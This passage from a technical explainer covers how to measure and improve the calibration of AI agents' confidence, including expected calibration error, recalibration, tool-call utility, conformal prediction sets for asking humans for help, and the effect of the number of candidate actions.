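Bins that are too wide hide errors. Suppose eight of the assistant's ten actions at 0.6 had been right instead of six. The assistant would then be underconfident by 0.2 on those actions and overconfident by 0.2 on the ten at 0.9, for an ECE of 0.20. In a single bin from 0.5 to 1, which would contain all 20 actions, mean confidence and accuracy would both be 0.75, so the errors would cancel and ECE would be zero.

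Bins that are too narrow inflate ECE. If the original 20 confidences differed slightly and each action had its own bin, every bin would have an accuracy of 0 or 1. ECE would then be about 0.41, even though the agent would be no worse calibrated.

The number of bins can change ECE substantially on real data. *Calibrated Enough to Know, Not Calibrated to Act* (Aggarwal, August 2026) examined 257 forecasts in which language models committed to a prediction about whether a share price would rise. The ECE of these forecasts was 0.079 with 5 bins, 0.211 with 10 and 0.208 with 15. The 5-bin figure is probably low because opposite errors cancelled within a bin. When the models put the chance of a rise at 55–65%, prices rose 35% of the time, and when they put it at 35–45%, prices rose 67% of the time. A bin from 40% to 60% can include forecasts from both groups. Anyone who used only 5 bins could have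 concluded that the forecasts were fairly well calibrated. Aggarwal relies instead on the Brier score, which was 0.281, worse than the 0.250 from answering "50%" every time.

Small samples also bias ECE upward, because chance deviations in either direction increase it. A perfectly calibrated agent that gives ten actions a confidence of 0.9 and ten a confidence of 0.6 will rarely get exactly nine and six right. Over many such tests, its ECE averages 0.095, and it is 0.10 or more in about 61% of them. The assistant's score of 0.10 is therefore no evidence that it is miscalibrated. With 100 actions at each confidence level, the average ECE from chance alone falls to about 0.03.

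Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, studied this bias by simulating models whose true calibration error they knew. The bias was worst for perfectly calibrated models, so the usual calculation most distorts the scores of the best-calibrated agents. Bins with equal numbers of actions gave less bias than bins of equal width, and the best number of bins grew with the sample size. They also proposed adding bins for as long as accuracy never falls from one bin to the next. In a comparison on ten image classifiers, using this rule identified the best recalibration method for seven, while using the standard 15 bins identified it for three.

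The rule assumes that higher confidence never goes with lower accuracy, which is reasonable for image classifiers but was false for Aggarwal's forecasts. For those forecasts, the rule would probably have stopped at one bin and reported only the difference between the average forecast, 49.1%, and the share of prices that rose, 50.6%. A tester should plot accuracy against confidence before trusting any automatic choice of bins.

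Testers can use simulation to estimate how much ECE would arise by chance. They keep the agent's stated confidences, randomly mark each action right or wrong using its confidence as the probability of being right, and compute ECE on the simulated outcomes. Repeating this a few hundred times gives the range to expect from a perfectly calibrated agent. Khan and Misri ran 300 such simulations for each group of questions. The 95th percentile was about 0.05 for a group of 681 questions and 0.20 for a group of 25, so an ECE of 0.15 would be a clear problem in the larger group but within the range expected by chance in the smaller one.

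Other methods correct the estimate. *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* (2019) subtracts an approximation of the bias from the binned figure. Smooth ECE replaces the bins with a moving average that gives nearby confidences more weight. *V-ECE* (Berta, Braun and colleagues, 2026) fits a curve of accuracy against confidence on part of the data and uses it only to classify each remaining action's confidence as too high or too low. It adds confidence minus outcome to the total if the confidence is classified as too high, and outcome minus confidence if it is classified as too low. Wrong classifications shrink the total on average, so the expected estimate is at or below the true error. Binned ECE tends to overestimate the error, so the two figures together give a rough range for it.

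All these calculations treat actions as independent, but actions from the same run are not. If a tester labels every step with the outcome of its run, thirty steps from one run may provide little more information than a single step. Hathidara notes that intervals computed by resampling single steps therefore understate the uncertainty. Resampling whole tasks avoids this problem.

### Recalibration

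An overconfident agent may still rank its actions usefully. Matsnev asked agents for their confidence in three ways, and the figures were too high to read as probabilities but could help sort good steps from bad. Recalibration corrects such figures without changing the agent. The tester uses labelled actions to fit a map from reported to corrected confidence, then measures ECE on actions not used in the fitting. Measuring it on the same actions would make almost any flexible map look excellent.

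Temperature scaling is the simplest such map. It converts a confidence p into log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)), divides by a temperature T, and converts the result back. A T above 1 moves confidences towards 0.5, and a T below 1 moves them away. For the assistant's 20 actions, the best-fitting T is about 2.4, which turns 0.9 into 0.71 and 0.6 into 0.54. ECE on these actions falls from 0.10 to about 0.035. Some error remains because any T that lowers the 0.9 also lowers the 0.6, which should stay the same.

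Platt scaling adds a second parameter, which shifts all the log-odds up or down. *EmbodiedMonitor* (2026) fits a map of this form to the confidence with which robot agents judge their own progress, and puts all the data from each task in either the fitting set or the test set. Otherwise the map could be fitted to the difficulty of a particular task and then tested on that same task.

Isotonic regression finds the best-fitting step function that never goes down as confidence rises, without assuming a formula. For the assistant, it would turn 0.9 into 0.7 and leave 0.6 as it is, which would reduce ECE on these 20 actions to zero. When a group with higher confidence is less accurate than the group below it, the method merges them and gives both the same figure. This flexibility requires more data. In Khan and Misri's tests, temperature scaling was close to its best with 10 labelled questions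 per group, while Platt scaling needed about 20 to come near it and isotonic regression about 80.

Recalibration corrects consistently exaggerated confidence, and only for the kind of decision on which the tester fitted it. When Khan and Misri fitted a single temperature to all their questions, ECE rose from 0.073 to 0.173, because the overconfident and underconfident groups needed opposite corrections. Fitting a separate temperature for each group reduced the groups' average error from 0.143 to 0.073. Across 33 versions of the model, separate temperatures helped 31 when the test questions came from the same mixture as the fitting questions, but only 21 when they came from a set left out of the fitting. An assistant that gets a new tool therefore needs new labelled actions for recalibration.

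Recalibration cannot identify which of an agent's actions are doubtful. Any strictly increasing map keeps every pair of actions in the same order of confidence, so AUROC does not change. If a wrong action has confidence 0.8 and a right one has 0.7, the wrong action still ranks higher after recalibration. Isotonic regression can create ties, which may move AUROC slightly up or down, but it never reverses a pair. Temperature scaling applied to the scores of all the candidates at once never changes which action ranks first in a decision, but it can slightly change how confident one decision looks compared with another.

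Perfectly correcting the assistant's confidences to 0.7 and 0.6 lowers its Brier score from 0.245 to 0.225. That is 0.0025 better than the constant agent's 0.2275, a difference equal to the assistant's resolution. The correction doesn't change that resolution, and AUROC remains 0.55.

Experiments with language models show the same limit. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), isotonic regression cut the ECE of stated confidence from 0.16–0.27, depending on the model, to 0.005–0.032. But the AUROC of stated confidence was only 0.53–0.60, compared with 0.63–0.75 for a score based on token probabilities, and this kind of correction could not close that gap. *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* (2026) found that replacing each score with the accuracy of its bin minimised ECE but made AUROC worse, as one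 would expect when every action in a bin receives the same score.

### Scoring confidence by the decisions it leads to

ECE, the Brier score and AUROC don't measure how useful confidence scores will be in practice, because that depends on how much harm a mistake does. Subramani and colleagues, whose MICE method estimates confidence in a tool call from a model's internal activations, proposed expected tool-calling utility, a measure that takes this harm into account.

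The measure gives a value to each of four outcomes: executing a right call (tp), executing a wrong one (fp), holding back a right one (fn) and holding back a wrong one (tn). With confidence p, executing is worth p × tp + (1 − p) × fp on average, and holding back is worth p × fn + (1 − p) × tn. Executing is the better choice when

p > (tn − fp) / ((tp − fn) + (tn − fp))

Subramani and colleagues simplify this by awarding 1 credit for executing a right call and none for holding back. If executing a wrong call costs L credits, the threshold becomes L / (1 + L), and

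utility = (right calls executed − L × wrong calls executed) / all calls

The evaluation uses three levels of risk: low (L = 1/9, threshold 0.1), medium (L = 1, threshold 0.5) and high (L = 9, threshold 0.9). It also averages the utility over all thresholds between 0 and 1.

Applied to the 20 actions, the formula separates agents that ECE confuses.

| Agent | L = 1 | L = 2 | L = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
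| Reports 0.9 or 0.6 | 0.30 | 0.05 | −0.25 |
| Same agent, recalibrated to 0.7 or 0.6 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0 |
| Always reports 0.65 | 0.30 | 0 | 0 |

When a mistake costs 4 credits, the confidence threshold for executing an action is 0.8. The overconfident agent executes its ten actions rated at 0.9, gaining 7 credits and losing 12, for a net loss of 5. Recalibration prevents this loss. When a mistake costs 2 credits, the threshold is 0.67, and only an agent that can tell its better actions from its worse ones gains anything.

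Subramani and colleagues tested the MICE classifier on 750 calls with three small Llama models, using a synthetic data set of English requests that call for 50 different tools. They compared it with the raw probability of the call and with a kernel regression, which recalibrates that probability by averaging the accuracy of past calls with similar scores. The table shows the version of MICE that uses a random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees. Calibration error in the table is smooth ECE.

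| Model | Confidence score | Calibration error | Utility, medium risk | Utility, high risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | Raw probability | 0.184 | 0.015 | −0.323 |
| | Kernel regression | 0.039 | 0.027 | 0.000 |
| | MICE | 0.040 | 0.100 | 0.024 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Raw probability | 0.229 | −0.129 | −0.579 |
| | Kernel regression | 0.032 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| | MICE | 0.032 | 0.072 | 0.023 |
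| Llama 3.2 3B | Raw probability | 0.312 | −0.209 | −1.528 |
| | Kernel regression | 0.027 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| | MICE | 0.041 | 0.071 | 0.013 |

Recalibrating the raw probability removed most of the calibration error and all of the losses at high risk, but it scored zero there, the same as an agent that never executes a call. MICE had about the same calibration error but scored higher at medium risk for every model, because the activations it uses contain information that the raw probability lacks.

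MICE's gains at high risk were small. For Llama 3 8B, it scored 0.024, while a perfect score would be roughly 0.4, the share of calls that are right. For Llama 3.2 3B, the gain was not statistically significant. The random forest also did worse on tools missing from its training data. At high risk it lost between 0.008 and 0.068 credits per call on these tools, so never calling them would have been better.

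*The ACUTE Protocol* replaces MICE's comparison of decoded text with summaries of the activations that take less computation. Its utility measure also gives credit for withholding a wrong call, and is divided by the score of a perfect estimator, making 1 the maximum. On tool calls by a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters, isotonic regression on the raw probability had a calibration error of 0.021 and a utility of 0.795. A classifier trained on activations from the model's later layers had three times the calibration error, 0.063, but a higher utility, 0.872, so choosing by calibration error alone would have meant picking the less useful method. The classifier's advantage in utility almost disappeared on summaries of scientific papers, where it scored 0.784 and isotonic regression scored 0.778.

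## Building sets of actions that contain a right one at a chosen rate

Unlike recalibration, which changes an agent's confidence figures to match its record, conformal prediction leaves the figures unchanged. The tester chooses an error level e and uses labelled cases to set a confidence threshold below which the agent may rule out an action. The remaining actions form the prediction set. On average, these sets contain a right action in at least a share 1 − e of decisions.

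### Finding the cut-off

The most common version is split conformal prediction. "Split" means that the tester keeps the labelled cases for this purpose apart from any that went into training or tuning the model. For a single decision with one right action, it has four steps:

1. Collect N labelled decisions of the kind the agent will face.
2. Give each one a score of 1 minus the agent's confidence in the right action.
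3. Sort the scores from smallest to largest and take the one in position ⌈(N + 1)(1 − e)⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up. Call this score q.
4. At each new decision, keep every action with a confidence of at least 1 − q.

Suppose a tester has 19 labelled requests for the office assistant and accepts one miss in ten, so e = 0.10. Since (19 + 1) × 0.9 = 18, q is the 18th smallest score. If the four largest scores are 0.60, 0.70, 0.79 and 0.94, q is 0.79 and the cut-off is 1 − 0.79 = 0.21. For the request about Sam, only cancelling Tuesday's meeting (0.62) and cancelling Thursday's (0.30) reach the cut-off, so the assistant asks which one the user means.

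Ren and colleagues also use a cut-off of 0.21 in their bowl-and-microwave example. Their robot planner gives 0.44 to putting the plastic bowl in the microwave, 0.41 to putting the metal bowl in the microwave, 0.08 to putting the plastic bowl in the recycling bin and 0.03 to putting the metal bowl in the landfill bin. Only the first two are above the cut-off, so they stay in the set and the robot asks, "Which one, plastic or metal?"

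A lower error level e makes the agent more cautious. With the same 19 cases and e = 0.20, q is the 16th score, 0.60, and the cut-off rises to 0.40. The assistant would cancel Tuesday's meeting without asking, but the robot would still ask, because both bowls are above 0.40. With e = 0.05, q is the largest score, 0.94, and the cut-off falls to 0.06, which adds the recycling bin to the robot's set.

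With e = 0.01, the formula selects the 20th of 19 scores, which doesn't exist, so the agent has to keep every action. An error level of 10% requires at least 9 labelled cases, 5% requires 19, and 1% requires 99. *Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration* (Mouzouni, 2026) had 82 labelled programming problems, too few for an error level of 1%.

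### Why the sets reach the chosen coverage

The proof assumes only that the labelled cases and the new case are exchangeable, meaning that they are equally likely to have come in any order. This holds if they are all drawn at random from the same stock of requests. Because the assumption concerns only the cases, the proof works however inaccurate the model's confidence is.

Take the 19 old scores and add the score of the new case. Nobody can compute the new score yet, because nobody knows which action is right, but it has some value. If no two scores are equal, exchangeability makes the new one equally likely to be the smallest of the 20, the second smallest, and so on up to the largest. The right action is in the new prediction set exactly when its confidence is at least 1 − q, which means that its score is at most q. Since q is the 18th smallest of the old scores, this happens exactly when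 the new score ranks 18th or lower among all 20. The probability is 18/20, or 0.90. In general,

P(the set contains the right action) = ⌈(N + 1)(1 − e)⌉ / (N + 1) ≥ 1 − e

The "+ 1" counts the new case. A tester who left it out and took the 18th of 20 old scores, which looks like the 90th percentile, would get coverage of 18/21, or about 86%.

Rounding up adds at most 1/(N + 1) to the coverage. Tied scores can add much more, though they never reduce it. This matters when confidence is based on agreement, because ten samples allow only eleven different values. Mouzouni asks a model each question ten times, ranks the different answers by frequency, and uses the rank of the first acceptable answer as the score. On school mathematics problems, GPT-4.1's most frequent answer was nearly always right, so most scores were 1 and coverage was 95.6%, above the 90% target.

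Exchangeability fails if the tester calibrates on hand-picked hard requests and the agent then receives ordinary ones. It also fails when the developer updates the model, because the new version gives different confidences. The tester can usually reuse the labels after an update, but needs new confidences and a new cut-off. If the mix of requests has shifted only slightly, Mouzouni suggests giving more weight to the labelled cases that resemble the new ones. The steps of one run are not exchangeable either, because each action changes what the agent sees next. Ren and colleagues therefore calibrate on whole runs.

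### An average over requests and over samples

Coverage can be 90% overall and still differ widely between kinds of request. If two thirds of requests are clear and the assistant's sets contain the right action for 98% of them, coverage on the ambiguous third can be as low as 74% with overall coverage still at 90%. Users most need the set to contain the right action when the request is ambiguous. The proof also works within a single kind of request, so a tester with enough labelled cases of each kind can find a separate cut-off for each.

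The 90% is also an average over the labelled cases that the tester might have drawn. In practice the tester draws one set, which fixes the cut-off. When there are no ties, a cut-off's long-run coverage follows a beta distribution with parameters k and N + 1 − k, where k is the position of q. For the 19 requests, the parameters are 18 and 2, so the mean is 0.90, but there is about an 8% chance that the true coverage is below 0.80. With 50 cases, by Mouzouni's calculation, coverage falls below 0.85 about 11% of the time. Enlarging the test set afterwards measures the cut-off's coverage more precisely but doesn't change it.

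Ren and colleagues deal with this by using 400 labelled cases and choosing a stricter error level, so that the cut-off reaches the coverage they want with 99% probability. For 85% coverage, this means calibrating as if the target were about 89%. Labelling 400 single decisions took them an hour and a half, a small effort compared with the harm of wrongly deleting a calendar.

### Adding up confidences instead

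The main alternative to a fixed cut-off is the cumulative score, usually called APS, for adaptive prediction sets. The tester ranks the actions in each labelled case by confidence and adds up the confidences from the top, stopping once the right action is included. If c₁ is the highest confidence, c₂ the next, and the right action has rank r, then

score = c₁ + c₂ + … + cᵣ

For the request about Sam, the score is 0.62 if the user meant Tuesday and 0.92 if the user meant Thursday. The tester finds q in the same position as before. At a new decision, the agent adds actions to the set, from most to least confident, until their total confidence reaches q. The same proof applies because the set includes any right action whose score is at most q.

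With q at 0.90, the assistant keeps Tuesday and Thursday, which total 0.92. In the microwave example, the two bowls total only 0.85, so the robot adds the recycling bin and keeps three options instead of the two it kept with the cut-off of 0.21. The rules differ most when the agent has no idea what to do. If five options each have a confidence of 0.20, the cumulative rule keeps all five, while the cut-off leaves an empty set, which counts as a miss.

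Ren and colleagues cite a theorem that the fixed cut-off gives the smallest sets on average for a given coverage if the model's confidences are true probabilities. Real confidences rarely are, so choosing between the two scores requires testing them.

*When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026) compares both rules on robot tasks, such as putting a cup in one of two bins, with a coverage target of 85%. It also tests a third rule, which stops at a fixed total without calibration on labelled cases. With the best confidence score, the fixed cut-off gave the best balance between coverage and the number of questions asked. The uncalibrated total made the robot ask too many questions about clear instructions, and the cumulative rule missed the target on ambiguous ones.

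I would not drop the cumulative rule on this evidence.

With only 40 test cases per task, a measured coverage of 85% has a standard error of nearly 6 points. Yuan and colleagues also describe the cumulative rule as stopping at 1 − q instead of q. If they ran it that way, the incorrect stopping point, rather than the rule itself, would have made its sets too small.

### KnowNo and the lettered list

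Ren and colleagues believe their planner, KnowNo, was the first to apply conformal prediction to planning with a language model. An agent that writes free text has no fixed list of candidate actions, so KnowNo has the model write its own options and then choose one by letter. The prompt asks for options that differ in meaning. The system adds "an option not listed here", shuffles the five options, and uses the model's probability for each letter as its confidence in that option.

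The obvious shortcut is to use the probability that the model would write each sentence. Ren and colleagues tried this on a simulated table of blocks and bowls, with a target of 85%, using both the raw product of the token probabilities and a length-corrected version.

| What the instruction left vague | Help rate, lettered list | Help rate, raw sentence probability | Help rate, corrected for length |
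|---|---|---|---|
| Which object ("receptacle" for a bowl) | 0.18 | 0.32 | 0.36 |
| Where to put it ("next to") | 0.69 | 0.82 | 0.88 |
| How many ("a few blocks") | 0.79 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Sentence probabilities did worst on vague numbers, where the options varied most in length. But correcting for length didn't improve the results, so length can't be the whole explanation. Asking the model for a letter seems to produce a better judgement as well as a fairer comparison.

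Confidence based on agreement among repeated answers can be zero for the right option. With 20 differently worded prompts, the model sometimes never chose the right option, and a set could then include it only by including every option.

When all four proposals are wrong, no cut-off could produce a set that contains a right answer without the option "not listed here". If the person selects that option from the set, they also supply the missing action.

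Mouzouni's results show how much such an option can inflate coverage. GPT-4.1 answered 500 questions from the MMLU exam, and for 15.2% of them none of its 20 samples was right. Coverage was 83.8%, short of the 90% target. It rose to 98.0% when "none of the sampled answers" counted as a correct member of the set for those questions. But that option was in 89% of the sets, including every set where all ten samples agreed, because it then ranked second and the cut-off admitted the top two. An agent that asked for help whenever its set held more than one option would have asked almost every time. KnowNo avoids this problem by giving the extra option its own confidence, but that helps only if the model can detect when its list lacks a right option. Testers should report how much of the coverage comes from the extra option.

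### The kitchen test

Ren and colleagues tested KnowNo on a mobile robot in an office kitchen, where it fetched drinks and snacks, put things in drawers and sorted rubbish into three bins. The target was again 85%. They compared it with simple thresholding, which adds options in order of confidence until their combined confidence reaches a fixed total. They tuned that total in simulation so that both methods would produce correct plans at the same rate.

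| Method | Model | Correct plans | Average set size | Help rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KnowNo | PaLM 2-L | 0.87 | 2.22 | 0.67 |
| Simple thresholding | PaLM 2-L | 0.87 | 2.38 | 0.81 |
| Never asks | PaLM 2-L | 0.62 | – | 0 |
| KnowNo | PaLM 2-L, tuned to follow instructions | 0.86 | 1.86 | 0.67 |
| KnowNo | GPT-3.5 | 0.87 | 2.50 | 0.86 |

KnowNo got as many plans right as simple thresholding did, while asking for help 14 percentage points less often. It still asked for help about two thirds of the time. Only one of the seven types of instruction was designed to leave the goal open, as in "Put the Coke in the drawer" when there are two drawers. A planner that understood the other six types well would have needed much less help.

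The guarantee covers only the plan, not whether the robot carries it out successfully. The robot completed only 76% of the tasks, because its arm and control software carried out about 86% of the actions successfully. The guarantee also depends on the person who helps, who is assumed in the proof to always pick a right action if the set has one and otherwise stop the robot. If people chose wrongly 5% of the time when asked, then at a help rate of 0.67 their mistakes would lower the success rate by up to about 3 percentage points. Office users who click the first option to dismiss a question could easily choose wrongly more often.

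### A poor model gets larger sets

The last two rows of the table come from tests without the robot. GPT-3.5 had a strong bias towards the letters D and E and against A and B, regardless of the options' content. KnowNo still produced correct plans 87% of the time with GPT-3.5, but the help rate rose from 0.67 to 0.86.

When a model gives low confidence to right actions, the labelled cases get high scores. That raises q and lowers the cut-off, so more wrong actions stay in the set alongside the right one.

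Mouzouni found the same pattern within one family of models. On school mathematics, the average set held 1.00 answers for GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini and 1.35 for the weaker GPT-4.1 nano. On MMLU, the averages were 1.11, 1.12 and 1.17, respectively.

Coverage of 90% against a target of 90% is mostly evidence that the tester calibrated properly. To compare two agents, a tester should hold coverage fixed and compare set size or help rate, preferably both. The tuned version of PaLM 2-L had smaller sets than the original but asked for help just as often, because the tuning mainly shrank sets of three or four options, and the agent still asks when a set has two.

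### One acceptable action or all of them

Many requests have several right actions, and the score then has to say which of them counts. Ren and colleagues use the right action with the highest confidence, which guarantees that the set contains at least one right action at the chosen rate. Yuan and colleagues use the one with the lowest confidence, which guarantees that the set contains all of them:

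- at least one: score = 1 − highest confidence among the right actions
- all: score = 1 − lowest confidence among the right actions

The proof is the same for both rules, because each picks one action per case and the order of the cases still doesn't matter. The sets they produce can be very different. If three drinks are acceptable and have confidences of 0.55, 0.25 and 0.02, the score is 0.45 under the first rule and 0.98 under the second. A few cases like that push the confidence cut-off close to zero under the second rule, so the agent keeps almost every action.

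In one kitchen trial, the instruction was "Bring me something to drink", and tea, Red Bull and Pepsi were all acceptable. KnowNo's set contained only the tea, so the robot could fetch it without asking a question. If the set had been required to contain all three drinks, the robot would have had to ask an unnecessary question.

Another trial illustrates Yuan and colleagues' concern. The robot was told to "Put the soda in the drawer" when there were a Coke, a Sprite and two drawers. The person wanted the Coke in the top drawer, and KnowNo's set contained only that action, so the trial counts as covered. But the robot had guessed, which Ren and colleagues attribute to the model's bias towards top drawers.

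The choice of rule depends on how the tester labels such cases. KnowNo's labels record what the person wanted, so a robot that always guesses the top drawer is wrong whenever the person wants the other one, and its coverage falls. Yuan and colleagues label every plausible reading as right. A set containing one bin would then pass the at-least-one rule even if the user wanted the other bin, so they need the stricter rule to make the robot ask. For the office assistant, the at-least-one rule is better as long as the labels record which meeting the user meant. Figures from the two rules shouldn't be compared, since containing every right action is harder than containing one.

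### Training a planner to keep smaller sets

A model's knowledge determines the size of its sets, so researchers can try to train it to produce smaller ones. Wang, Vorobeychik and Kantaros (2025) did this in *CoFineLLM* with Gemma 3 1B, a small open model from Google. The model had to choose among six moves in a simulated grid: turn left, turn right, go forward, or pick up, drop or toggle an object.

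CoFineLLM adds a penalty to the usual training objective, which rewards confidence in the right action. The penalty applies when the model's confidences in the right action and in the strongest wrong action are both above the cut-off, and it grows with the distance between the wrong action's confidence and the cut-off. With a cut-off of 0.21 and confidences of 0.62 for the right action and 0.30 for the wrong one, the penalty is 0.09 times a chosen weight. When confidence in the right action is below the cut-off, the penalty is close to zero, so the model learns which action is right before it learns to rule out the others. The program recomputes the cut-off at intervals during training because the model's confidences keep changing.

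Before training, the model was confidently wrong, and conformal prediction responded by putting all six moves in every set. Coverage was 100%, and so was the help rate. These are the results on 400 new missions with a target of 95%:

| Training | Average set size | Help rate | Missions completed without help | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.00 | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Usual objective | 1.138 | 12.7% | 41.2% | 98.7% |
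| CoFineLLM | 1.109 | 9.7% | 49.8% | 98.7% |

Coverage in this table refers to whole missions, and the help rate refers to single steps. Most of the improvement came from ordinary training, which taught the model the task. The penalty then removed about a quarter of the remaining requests for help. Its benefit was larger at a coverage target of 85%, where the help rate fell from 3.7% to 1.0%, and smaller at 96%, where it fell from 14.4% to 13.3%. An older method that trains image classifiers to produce small sets failed on this model, leaving the help rate at 100%. That method lacks the usual training objective and provides almost no training signal when the model is confident in a wrong answer.

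Another test kept the old cut-off for 80 missions in a different grid, with traffic cones, fire hydrants and cars. The help rate was 6.0% and coverage was 98.1% with the penalty, compared with 11.7% and 95.1% without it. Coverage was not guaranteed, because the new missions were not exchangeable with the old ones. An agent with new tools or new users also lacks this guarantee, so its tester would need to label new cases before relying on the cut-off.

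## How the number of candidate actions changes the measures

The number of candidates, K, is how many actions the agent could take at a step, and the set size is how many of them it keeps in its prediction set. When the office assistant hesitates between Tuesday's meeting and Thursday's, K is 4 and the set size is 2. Keeping two actions narrows the choice a great deal if K is 50, but hardly at all if K is 3. A tester who compares agents or tasks with different values of K can easily mistake the effect of K for a difference in how well the agents know when they are uncertain.

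### Calibration error for the top action or for every candidate

There are two ways to compute calibration error when an agent scores all its candidate actions. One uses only the agent's confidence in the action it picks. The other treats each candidate as a separate prediction and averages the gaps between confidence and accuracy over all of them.

Take an agent that always gives its top action a confidence of 0.9 and is right 70% of the time. Each decision has exactly one right action. The agent spreads the remaining 0.1 evenly over the other K − 1 candidates, and when the top action is wrong, each of the others is equally likely to be right. The gaps are then:

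- top action: 0.9 − 0.7 = 0.2
- each other action: 0.3/(K − 1) − 0.1/(K − 1) = 0.2/(K − 1)

The top-action error is 0.20 for any number of candidates, K. The small gaps for the other K − 1 candidates also add up to 0.20, so the average over all candidates is 0.40/K. That is 0.10 with four candidates and 0.008 with fifty. The agent is equally overconfident in both cases, but the longer list makes its average error about twelve times smaller.

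Averaging calibration error over a long list of candidates gives every agent a low score. The confidences add up to 1, and so do the candidates' chances of being right, so with K candidates the gaps cannot total more than 2 or average more than 2/K. With fifty candidates, an agent that puts all its confidence on an action that is always wrong scores only 0.04. The Brier score shrinks in the same way if it is averaged over candidates. An agent that gives each of fifty actions a confidence of 0.02 does not distinguish between them, yet its averaged Brier score is about 0.02, close to the perfect score of zero.

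A tester should therefore report the top-action error, which describes the action the agent would carry out. If the agent also uses the other confidences to build prediction sets, the tester can add up the gaps and halve the total. In the example this gives 0.20 at any K.

The top-action error stays at 0.20 only because the example holds confidence and accuracy fixed. In practice, both tend to fall as the list grows. A random guess among K candidates is right 1/K of the time, so an agent that guesses with complete confidence has an error of 0.50 with two candidates, 0.75 with four and 0.98 with fifty. A longer list therefore leaves more room for overconfidence, but agents become more overconfident only if their accuracy falls faster than their confidence, which has to be measured.

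### Experiments with the number of answer options

Most of the evidence comes from exam questions. Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Can multiple-choice questions really be useful in detecting the abilities of LLMs?*, tested GPT-3.5-turbo on Chinese questions about maternal and infant care. ECE was 0.276 on true-or-false questions and 0.426 on questions with four options, so more options seem to make calibration worse.

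But the two formats differ in more than the number of options. In a true-or-false question the model judges one statement, while in a multiple-choice question it compares several answers and picks one. When the researchers reduced the multiple-choice options to two, ECE was 0.414, almost the same as with four, so the format probably explains most of the original difference.

They also varied the number of options on three other sets of questions:

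| Options | Mother and infant care | Chinese school subjects | Grade-school science | Simple mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.414 | 0.427 | 0.280 | 0.257 |
| 3 | 0.329 | 0.364 | 0.382 | 0.259 |
| 4 | 0.426 | 0.317 | 0.492 | 0.281 |

Li, Li and colleagues found no clear trend in ECE as the number of options increased. It rose in science, fell in the Chinese school subjects and hardly changed in mathematics. However, their design could easily have hidden a trend. The right answer always came last, so removing an option also moved the right answer, and GPT-3.5-turbo was sensitive to position. With the right answer in fourth place, the model got only 20% of the care questions right, which is worse than guessing. They also sorted about 300 questions per set into 100 bins, and such narrow bins inflate ECE.

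Kissling, Merdjanovska and Akbik (2026), in *Self-Aware Knowledge Probing*, came much closer to varying K alone. They took facts with 60 possible answers each and drew random subsets that always included the right one. The model scored the sentence completed with each answer, and they converted the scores into confidences that add up to 1. Because they drew the wrong answers at random, those in longer lists were more numerous but not systematically more plausible.

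Confidence and accuracy both fell as the lists of candidate actions grew. In ordinary generative models with fewer than a billion parameters, confidence fell faster than accuracy, so calibration error dropped considerably. The effect was weaker in larger models. For Qwen3.5-4B, the error rose at first because accuracy fell faster than confidence while the lists were short. The larger models' error levelled off after 15 to 20 options.

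Kissling and colleagues then checked whether K could explain why a second data set, with four options per question, had shown much higher calibration errors. They cut the first data set to five options. GPT-2 Large then had an accuracy of 49.0% and an error of 0.33 on the first set, while OPT-6.7B had 49.3% and 0.323 on the second. Most of the apparent difference between the data sets had come from the number of options. This is good evidence that K affects the top-action error, and that calibration figures from a four-option test shouldn't be compared with those from a sixty-option test. It is weaker evidence of which way an agent's error would move, since the largest model had 12 billion parameters and none of the models was choosing actions.

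Removing a single wrong option can change both accuracy and confidence. *SinhalaMMLU* (2025) tested this on Sri Lankan school-leaving exams, which normally have five options per question. With four options, every model became more accurate and confidence tended to rise, but the correlation between accuracy and confidence remained weak or inconsistent across models.

Giving models options has a much larger effect than changing the number of options. *Mind the Confidence Gap* (Chhikara, 2025) asked models 4,326 short factual questions, first without options and then with the right answer and three plausible wrong ones.

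| Model | Accuracy, no options | ECE, no options | Accuracy, four options | ECE, four options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 35.1% | 0.450 | 73.4% | 0.037 |
| GPT-4o mini | 8.5% | 0.750 | 47.4% | 0.320 |
| Llama 3 8B | 4.8% | 0.810 | 44.0% | 0.361 |

Lower calibration error with options doesn't necessarily mean that models are more aware of their limits. If nearly all of the error was overconfidence, average confidence is roughly accuracy plus ECE. For GPT-4o, that is 80% without options and 77% with them, and for GPT-4o mini it is 83% and 79%. The models were therefore about as confident with options as without them, and the error fell mainly because accuracy rose. Guessing accounts for part of that rise, since one of the four options was always right. An agent gets the same help in a test that always lists the right action, but loses it in real use when the list leaves out the right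 action.

### Coverage by chance

If one of K candidate actions is right, a set of m actions picked at random contains it with probability m/K. A random set of three actions therefore contains the right one 75% of the time when there are four candidates, and 6% of the time when there are fifty. An agent whose three-action sets reach 75% coverage does no better than chance with four candidates, but 12.5 times better than chance with fifty. If an agent's sets include every candidate, coverage and the chance level are both 100%.

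When several actions are right, chance does even better. With R right actions, and C(a, b) for the number of ways to choose b things from a,

chance level = 1 − C(K − R, m) / C(K, m)

*The 99% Success Paradox* (2026) discusses an agent with 58 tools, about four of which suit a typical task. By this formula, ten tools drawn at random include at least one suitable tool 54% of the time, and thirty do so 95% of the time. A system that selected thirty tools and reported 95% coverage would therefore be no better than choosing tools at random, even though its coverage would sound excellent.

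*How Many Tools Should an LLM Agent See?* (Repantis, Gawde and colleagues, 2026) uses a score called bits over random, the base-2 logarithm of the ratio of coverage to the chance level. A score of zero means coverage is no better than chance, and each extra bit means the ratio has doubled. The three-action sets above score 0 bits with four candidates and 3.6 bits with fifty. Once coverage has stopped rising, doubling the set size lowers the score by one bit, so sets that are larger than necessary score worse.

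The score can't replace coverage. With fifty candidates, an agent that keeps one action and covers the right one 10% of the time is five times better than chance, which scores 2.3 bits. An agent that keeps ten actions and covers the right one 90% of the time is 4.5 times better than chance, which scores 2.2 bits. The first agent scores slightly higher, but few people would prefer it. The score is useful for comparing agents with about the same coverage.

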